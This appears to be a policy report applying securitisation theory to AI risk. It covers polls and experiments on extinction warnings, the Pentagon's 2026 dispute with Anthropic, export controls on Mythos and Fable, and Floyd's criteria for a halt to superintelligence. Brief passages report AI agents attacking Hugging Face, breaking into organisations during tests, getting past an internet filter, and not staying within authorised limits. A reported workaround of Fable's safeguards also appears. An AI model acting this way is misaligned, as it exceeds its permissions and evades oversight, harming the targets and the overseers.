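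The figure for exceptional measures needs the most care. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition, and its 64 per cent figure combines people who never want superhuman AI with people who would wait for proof of safety. Respondents also give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. We would learn more by asking whether they would still support the measures if these meant, for example, higher taxes or a chance that China builds the system first.

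How much people care also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). It reports that around 60 per cent of people in this and other polls are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about its effects on jobs (57 per cent) or relationships (60 per cent). Yet when respondents ranked problems without prompting, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Ministers can safely ignore a widely shared concern if it hardly affects how people vote.

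Search data give the same impression. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT.

The analyst should also ask which threat people have accepted. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 per cent worried about its use to stir up political chaos. Neither result shows that people accepted a claim about extinction. The evidence from 2026 has the same limitation. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* describes politicians on both sides campaigning against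 AI, and protests that reportedly included gunshots and a petrol bomb. Much of this anger is about data centres, which people can oppose without believing that AI will kill them.

All three polls predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed some minds. Researchers at Harvard surveyed the audience of a public book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes questions about the size of the risk, people's confidence in their estimates, and how high a priority the problem should have. Separating these questions is useful, but people who attend a talk about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of the country.

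### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

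Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

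The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
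| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false.

The warnings made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, and on most measures they did not reduce concern about immediate harms. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the May experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). In June the effect was slightly positive. A simple average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so if the warnings do distract people from immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

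People in all the groups rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones. Reading five frightening headlines did not reverse that order.

Participants in the experiments could rate every danger highly, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a research council has a limited budget, so more for one problem can mean less for another. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is also sceptical that existential warnings distract institutions, and argues that they strengthen the case for regulating AI now. It allows that some distraction could occur if speakers discussed only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

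In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average.

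This method can only rank messages against each other, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. According to the abstract, the theme did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on communication, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, their result fits with the low ranking of AI in the five-country survey, and headlines can raise belief in a catastrophe by a quarter of a point without prompting people to act, for instance by writing a letter.

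### Are people who use AI harder to frighten?

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Antonio Max argues that people with direct experience of AI are harder to alarm, but the argument is only theoretical, and Max asks others to test it.

Some evidence supports him. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters considered risks to society more likely and more serious than AI experts did. The experts know the technology better, as the hypothesis requires, but they also earn their living from it, which could explain their lower concern equally well.

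Other evidence goes against him. The 1,134 people who signed the open letter of July 2026 work at AI companies and have more direct experience than almost anyone, yet they asked for a way to slow development. They chose to sign, so we cannot assume that their colleagues agree. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives a broader picture, based on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the three main debates it identifies is whether to slow down or speed up. If experience reliably made people resist alarming claims, we should expect less disagreement among the people who build the systems.

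Trippenbach and colleagues predict nearly the opposite of what Max predicts. They think extinction warnings fail because people respond to dangers they can relate to themselves, and this one is remote from their lives. They discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved American opinion about nuclear war although no viewer had lived through one. They answer that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

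The two predictions can be reconciled. Someone who has never used AI may have no reason to contradict an official who calls it a threat, and no reason to care either. Such a person would neither resist an emergency measure nor campaign for one. That lack of resistance is enough for an official who already has the necessary powers, but a campaigner who wants a new law needs people to care.

To test Max's claim, a researcher could randomly give half of a group of non-users a capable model for a month, then show everyone the same warning. Comparing existing users with non-users would not be enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their views. In the five-country survey, optimism about AI was concentrated among men and better-off people, who may also use it more. The kind of experience matters too, since pleasant help with emails would probably reassure people, but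 cleaning up after rogue agents at Hugging Face might not.

### What Sunak and von der Leyen did with the statement

The extinction statement appeared on 30 May 2023. *Big bang, low bar* reports that within months the question of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. In June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October he quoted the statement and warned that humanity could, in the most extreme cases, lose control of AI completely. He then said that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that Britain would not "rush to regulate", though he did set up an institute to test new models. The summit met at Bletchley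 Park the following week.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She called for the AI Act to be finished quickly and for an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. In the same speech she offered European start-ups access to the continent's supercomputers. In February 2025 she announced a plan in Paris to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI.

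Both leaders repeated the claim about danger, but neither asked for permission to break a rule. They then practised ordinary politics by spending money, holding meetings and balancing safety against growth.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a stronger claim about the uptake, that the story of catastrophic AI is creating political "lock-in effects". They mention von der Leyen's speech and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a year later, to chair a working group on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The appointment shows that someone who warns of extinction gained influence over the code. But putting an expert on a drafting committee is normal, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement.

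Their American example is weaker. They argue that the ties between Elon Musk and President Trump, and between technology investors and Vice-President Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of policymaking. But being friends with a speaker doesn't show that someone accepts his claims, and Vance's mockery of "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris is hard to square with their argument.

It is also hard to attribute the two leaders' actions to the statement itself. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, coverage of AI rose tenfold, linked AI more closely with danger and focused more on experts and political leaders. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the statement. Coverage had therefore already changed before the statement,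 and Sunak and von der Leyen might have given similar speeches without it.

### A verdict for each audience

The 2023 statement is a good case for practice because audiences have had years to respond to it. The analyst should set a closing date, here the end of 2024, to avoid changing the test later. She should also assess identification (whether each audience accepted that AI poses a risk of extinction comparable to nuclear war) separately from mobilisation (whether it accepted exceptional measures for that reason).

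| Audience | Main evidence | The danger | Exceptional measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American voters | 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed | Accepted, without much interest | Support in polls only | Partly accepted |
| House of Lords committee | Called fears for human existence exaggerated | Rejected, though it did not rule out catastrophe | Rejected | Rejected |
| Sunak and von der Leyen | Quoted the statement in major speeches | Accepted | Not adopted | Partly accepted |
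| Investors | Put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 | Unclear | No sign of acceptance | Rejected |
| AI engineers | Many signed, few stopped work | Accepted by many | Mostly rejected in practice | Partly accepted |
| Foreign governments at Bletchley | 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration | Accepted "catastrophic" harm, not extinction | Not adopted | Partly accepted |

The figures for voters come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that put the statement to about 2,400 American adults in early June 2023. In another American survey that year, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The searches and the low ranking of AI as a problem suggest that this support was shallow, although the polls alone would justify a verdict of "accepted".

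The Lords committee said in its February 2024 report that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. California's legislature was more receptive, and in August 2024 it passed the bill on catastrophic risks that OpenAI had opposed. The governor vetoed it the next month. An analyst who chose California instead of the Lords would have to change "rejected" to "partly accepted", because one formal audience, the legislature, consented and another, the governor, refused.

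The conclusion about whether investors accepted the claim is the least certain, because someone who buys a share in OpenAI may think the risk of extinction is nonsense, or may fear it and want a return in the meantime.

Researchers disagree sharply about this statement because they study different audiences. Bareis and colleagues look at presidents, committees and bills, and conclude that talk of extinction is shaping policy. Trippenbach and colleagues look at the public, and conclude that three years of such talk have produced no mass movement. Both can be right, since a few speakers can influence a prime minister without influencing most voters.

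None of these audiences completed a securitisation, partly because the statement's signatories requested no exceptional measure and so gave no formal audience anything to authorise. Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow the improvement of AI models allows a stricter test, because he named a measure. The result depends on which audience is considered. The heads of rival companies accepted at least part of his claim, but the American president, whose government could have made a slowdown binding, rejected it.

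## How to tell exceptional measures from ordinary regulation

By the time President Trump rejected a general slowdown of AI in September 2026, his government had already declared an American AI company a risk to national security and caused it to switch off two models. Officials spoke of danger in both cases, but frightening language often accompanies routine regulation, and a drastic measure can arrive in a dry letter from a licensing office. To classify a measure, an analyst has to look at what it does to existing rules. Four questions help:

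1. Does the measure break or suspend a rule that would otherwise bind?
2. Who authorised it?
3. Did they justify it by the claimed threat?
4. Does it end?

England's first coronavirus lockdown was exceptional because it suspended people's freedom to leave home. But ministers imposed it under a public health act of 1984, and the regulations had to be reviewed every 21 days and would lapse after six months. Parliaments often write emergency powers into law in advance, so an exceptional measure can still be legal.

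The answer about rules determines whether a measure is exceptional. The answer about justification shows whether a warning led to it, since officials can also use emergency powers for unrelated reasons. The answers about authority and duration show how far the measure is outside ordinary control.

Most measures do not suspend any rules. This report calls these measures precautionary if they follow the risk-based grammar and ordinary if they belong to politicisation. A voluntary measure depends on the consent of the people it restrains.

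### Why reporting duties usually fail the test

American drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about any serious side effect that is not on the label. Aircraft operators must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash. These duties can be expensive and embarrassing, but they are ordinary regulation. They add rules instead of suspending them, they apply to the whole industry, officials adopted them through the usual procedure, and companies can challenge them in court. They have no end date because the risks they address are ongoing. A missing end date is a warning sign mainly in emergency measures.

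The reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 AI order are harder to classify. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Critics thought that using it to collect information about commercial software stretched the law. The duties were much like those in medicine and aviation, but their legal basis was unusual, so "precautionary" describes them better than "ordinary". A reporting duty would become exceptional if, for example, an official imposed it overnight on a single company and forbade it to mention the duty.

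### Sorting five measures

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Rule it suspends | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on exports of AI chips | In force since October 2022, with many changes | Freedom to sell abroad | Exceptional at first, now closer to ordinary |
| Congressional commission's call for a Manhattan-style programme | A recommendation from November 2024 | None yet; it would push other customers' orders aside | A request for an exceptional measure |
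| EU powers over general-purpose models | Usable since 2 August 2026 | None | Precautionary |
| Illinois audit law | Dates from July 2026 | None | Ordinary |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None | Voluntary |

The US controls on chip exports to China are the hardest to classify as exceptional or ordinary. The Commerce Department imposed them without first asking for public comments, because Congress had exempted export controls from that procedure. Officials justified them by the military use that China could make of the chips, and they have no end date. But the United States has restricted exports of sensitive technology since the early Cold War. The biggest change is that officials have become more willing to bargain. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December Trump offered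 to allow a stronger one for 25 per cent. A government that believed the chips threatened national survival would presumably not allow their sale in return for a share of the revenue, so the controls, though still in force, now look more like trade policy.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted a programme "like the Manhattan Project" to race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. It recommended long-term contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The rating would suspend the ordinary rule that suppliers honour their contracts as agreed. But the commission can only recommend measures, and it asked Congress to set up the programme openly, unlike the original project. In November 2025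 Trump compared the ambition of his Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission is a research programme for using AI in science, and the comparison does not give it wartime powers.

The European Commission can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model. The power of recall does not by itself make this exceptional, because European authorities already have similar powers over toys and electrical goods. The EU's member states and parliament negotiated the law that grants these powers for about three years, and companies can take the Commission to court. The powers are precautionary because the Commission can use them before a model has hurt anyone.

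An audit duty like the one in Illinois is even milder, since listed companies have long paid outsiders to check their accounts. One could also call it precautionary if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, but the choice of label matters less than the fact that the duty doesn't suspend any rule.

Six companies signed the White House accord with Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. This placement is open to doubt because the signatories may not have felt free to refuse. Two weeks earlier Trump had boasted of his criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and one of the six had already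 been subject to that power twice that year.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side contests. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack people without human control. These limits did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

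That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in doing either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about who would make the final decision on permitted uses.

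The events that followed took little more than a week:

- On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei refused in public.
- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.
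- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal decision, relying on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.
- On 4 March Anthropic received the notice. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract and written that they were "very close here".

Trump's post on social media contains all five elements of a securitising move. The threat is a company that wants to "STRONG-ARM" the military, and the referent objects are American lives, the troops and national security. The word "IMMEDIATELY" conveys urgency, the measure is the ban, and the addressee is every agency. Trump also gave the military and some other users six months to stop using Claude. Six months seems a long time to keep using software from a company treated as a saboteur, although replacing it during a war with Iran was bound to be slow.

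The measures were exceptional. Hegseth did not use the normal procedures for excluding a contractor, which give the company notice and a chance to reply. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have ended the relationship gradually through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security law instead. Congress had passed that law and a similar one, but it did not vote on this decision. The designation had no end date. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings was even more exceptional, because the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it.

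### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, and the results so far contradict each other.

| | The case in San Francisco | The case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, passed in 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
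| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, for the Pentagon |
| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon by two to one |
| Latest step | The government was expected to challenge the ruling | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) gives the date of Lin's first ruling. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that in August she permanently blocked the designation under the older law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair hearing. In her view, the 2010 law applies to covert sabotage, not to a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

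She also tested the claim of urgency, which securitisation theorists seldom do. American officials may act first and hear objections later when delay would defeat the purpose, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the state freezes it. Lin found no such urgency here. Hegseth also had to determine that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the government's records don't show that anyone considered any.

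The Washington judges deferred more to the government. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority upheld the designation, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about whether Anthropic's conduct met the law's definition. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier can be a security risk without hostile intent.

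Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. Its lawyers argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The objection is serious because, if officials can designate any supplier whose terms they dislike, a power that Congress created to use against spies and saboteurs becomes an ordinary tool for negotiating contracts.

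Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the petition on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the practical position resembles the one MeriTalk described after the first pair of rulings in April. Anthropic cannot have Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it.

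### Was the danger the reason?

Amodei had warned that an unreliable model should not be in charge of weapons. Hegseth treated this caution as the threat, so the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was not a response to the dangers that Anthropic describes. Even the D.C. Circuit, which declined to stay the designation, wrote in April that the "impetus" for it was a refusal by Anthropic, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

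Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company thought somebody had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic replied that once the military has installed a model, the company cannot reach it, see what users type, or switch it off. The government did not contest this. Its lawyers argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws that officials could not find by inspecting it as they would hardware. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes their description of AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". This is a real problem, but the government conceded that it applies to every company's models.

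Other government actions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the product he later called a risk. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

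The Pentagon's better argument is about control. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves a say over lawful uses. A commander could reasonably worry about that without thinking Anthropic is malicious. Michael also claims that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. But if control was the problem, the department could have bought from another supplier without forbidding a maker of army boots to use Claude for its accounts.

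Retaliation explains that extra severity better. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon probably wanted to end the contract for reasons of control and did much of the rest out of anger. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and said the company would not allow battlefield management or weapons development. The court record mentions only the two narrower restrictions by the end of the negotiations.

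### The export controls of June 2026

The Commerce Department's action that summer is a better candidate for the use of exceptional power against a danger that Anthropic had itself described. The company had at first given Mythos only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. In June it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that was suitable for the public. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to stop all use of both models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic disabled both models for its customers.

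Gold (2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*) reports that the government ordered the export control after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic called the workaround simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. Dozens of security executives agreed that the order was a mistake. One of them, Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*) that the normal response is to tell the company and let it repair the flaw, and that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had decided. The executives may have been right that officials overestimated the danger, but officials can do so sincerely, so the mistake would not show that they had another motive.

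Amazon's motives are harder to read, because it owns part of Anthropic and also sells rival models. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out, which suggests that the old quarrel continued. But Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to deal with. Officials' treatment of a competitor also suggests that more than a grudge was involved. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, though this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

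The controls lasted 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government first let selected American organisations use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look harder for security flaws, work with officials on safety procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to require licences again if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

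The ban was exceptional and brief, but it left a lasting arrangement that resembles ordinary regulation for one company. No legislature debated the arrangement, and other developers cannot read it as a rule for their own conduct. OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6 but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Investors also noticed, and Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

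### When a company stops itself

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

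OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

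These pauses are hard to classify using the test. The companies justified them by citing a danger, and at least some were temporary, but they suspended no rule that bound the companies, since a firm may stop training its own models whenever it likes. No state ordered the pauses, though OpenAI had recently seen the Commerce Department act against a rival.

The term "securitisation" seems too broad if it covers decisions inside a company, where managers declare an emergency to staff and directors and set aside the normal business plan. It would then apply to every factory that stops a production line after an accident. In 1982 Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles of Tylenol after somebody poisoned capsules in the Chicago area and seven people died. The recall was dramatic and saved the brand, but people usually call it good crisis management rather than securitisation.

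Wæver's theory is about speakers who claim a special right to act against others, or at least to escape rules that protect others. A company that pauses gives up freedom instead of claiming it, so the pauses fit under the existing category "voluntary". The analyst should also note who bears the restraint, because this can change. If OpenAI broke a contract with its customers and cited an emergency as justification, it would be suspending a rule that protects someone else. If a company used its pause to argue for restricting its competitors, the pause would become part of a securitising move, as it arguably did when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

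A company that pauses voluntarily decides for itself when to start, whether the pause has worked and when to end it. Outsiders cannot easily tell a pause made out of caution from a delay the company needed anyway for technical reasons. The pause may still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of fear than a restraint the company could not lift by itself.

### The American change of course in 2025

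Desecuritisation, the return of an issue from emergency to ordinary politics, is also easy to misread. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, including its requirement that developers report their tests. The duties Biden had imposed were mild, so removing them was closer to deregulation than to desecuritisation. The replacement order Trump signed three days later aimed to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and gave national security as one of its purposes. Officials had largely switched from talking about what AI might do to people to talking about what would happen if America fell behind.

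In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on freedom of speech. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new American name contains neither "safety" nor "security", though writers often describe both changes as a move from one to the other.

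Britain's AI Safety Institute changed its name more than its work when it became the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests a shift in focus from accidents to enemies, but in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million programme of research on a safety problem, alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. An analyst who wants to know whether an institution has dropped a threat from its agenda should look at its budget and research before its name.

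The American centre remained interested in weapons and hacking, but it also began to examine foreign models for hidden dangers. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the centre's new name, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". A year later his department invoked national security to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

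The repeal of the milder instrument was probably not the main reason the government used such a blunt one. Gold writes that the episode showed the lack of a consistent regulatory framework, and in 2026 Trump signed an order that restored part of Biden's approach on a voluntary basis, inviting companies to give officials early access to advanced models. But the lack of an agreed procedure for deciding what to do with information was probably a bigger problem than a lack of information, since Anthropic had briefed several agencies on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it.

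## How to judge whether emergency treatment is justified

Audiences can be wrong about whether there is an emergency. In 2003 Tony Blair won a parliamentary vote for war after warning of Iraqi weapons that did not exist. In the early 1980s American officials largely ignored AIDS, which killed nearly everybody who developed it.

Analysts can use securitisation theory to determine whether people have securitised AI, by studying speakers, audiences and measures. To judge whether people should securitise it, analysts need factual and moral premises from outside the theory about how dangerous AI is, whether emergency measures would help, and what governments should be allowed to do to people in the name of safety.

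### Wæver's preference for ordinary politics

Wæver's default position is that people should deal with problems through ordinary politics. He thinks any securitisation narrows the available choices and gives more power to a small elite. These reasons come up in an exchange between Rita Floyd and four critics that begins with Floyd's *Symposium introduction*. One of the critics, the political scientist Paul Roe, contrasts the "silence and speed" of securitisation with the debate and deliberation of ordinary politics. Wæver also warns that a government may exploit an emergency to expand its own power, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat this warning.

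He also worried that calling poverty or pollution a security issue would bring "us against them" reasoning into areas that had not needed it.

The preference is only a default, and the 1998 book allows that emergency treatment may be better in a particular case. Floyd thinks the pandemic has made the default harder to defend, because lockdowns worked and millions of people still died.

### Floyd's criteria

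Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), tries to replace the general preference with a test. She adapts it from the just war tradition, which has spent centuries asking when killing in war is permissible. By securitisation she means more than alarming words that an audience accepts. She is concerned with measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm they do or risk. Beginning such measures is permissible if they meet five conditions:

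1. There is a real threat. With a sufficiently high probability, it endangers the survival or essential character of people, a political or social order, an ecosystem or a species.
2. The referent object deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state does only if it meets the basic needs of its own people and respects those of outsiders.
3. The securitising actor sincerely intends to protect that referent object.
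4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and the only good that counts is protection from the threat.
5. Emergency measures have a better chance of removing the threat than less harmful alternatives.

The first condition has priority because Floyd holds that none of the others can be met without it. She also sets rules for conduct, under which emergency measures must target only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Emergency treatment must end once the threat is gone, or immediately if it is unjustified. These standards are so demanding that Floyd admits in her book there may be no real case that meets them.

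### An enforced halt to superintelligence

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries sign a treaty against training AI models above a certain size. Inspectors visit large data centres, and governments track advanced chips. Members can impose sanctions on a country that tries to build superintelligence anyway, and can attack its data centres if sanctions fail. The ban lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely.

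Much of this would be normal between countries that had agreed to it, as inspections of nuclear plants already are. Floyd's test is needed for the coercive measures, which include closing down lawful research and using force against countries that never signed the agreement.

| Criterion | What would have to be true of the halt | Disputed facts about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat | Superintelligence is likely enough to destroy humanity | Whether anybody can build it soon, and whether its makers could control it |
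| Worthy referent object | Humanity deserves protection | None |
| Sincere intent | Governments want to prevent a catastrophe and are not just protecting a lead | None; this depends on the governments |
| Proportion | The halt prevents more harm than it causes | How likely a catastrophe is, and how much good the delayed systems would have done |
| Better prospect | The halt would work better than testing, licensing or a slower pace | Whether dangerous training will still need large data centres, and whether tests can reveal a dangerous model |

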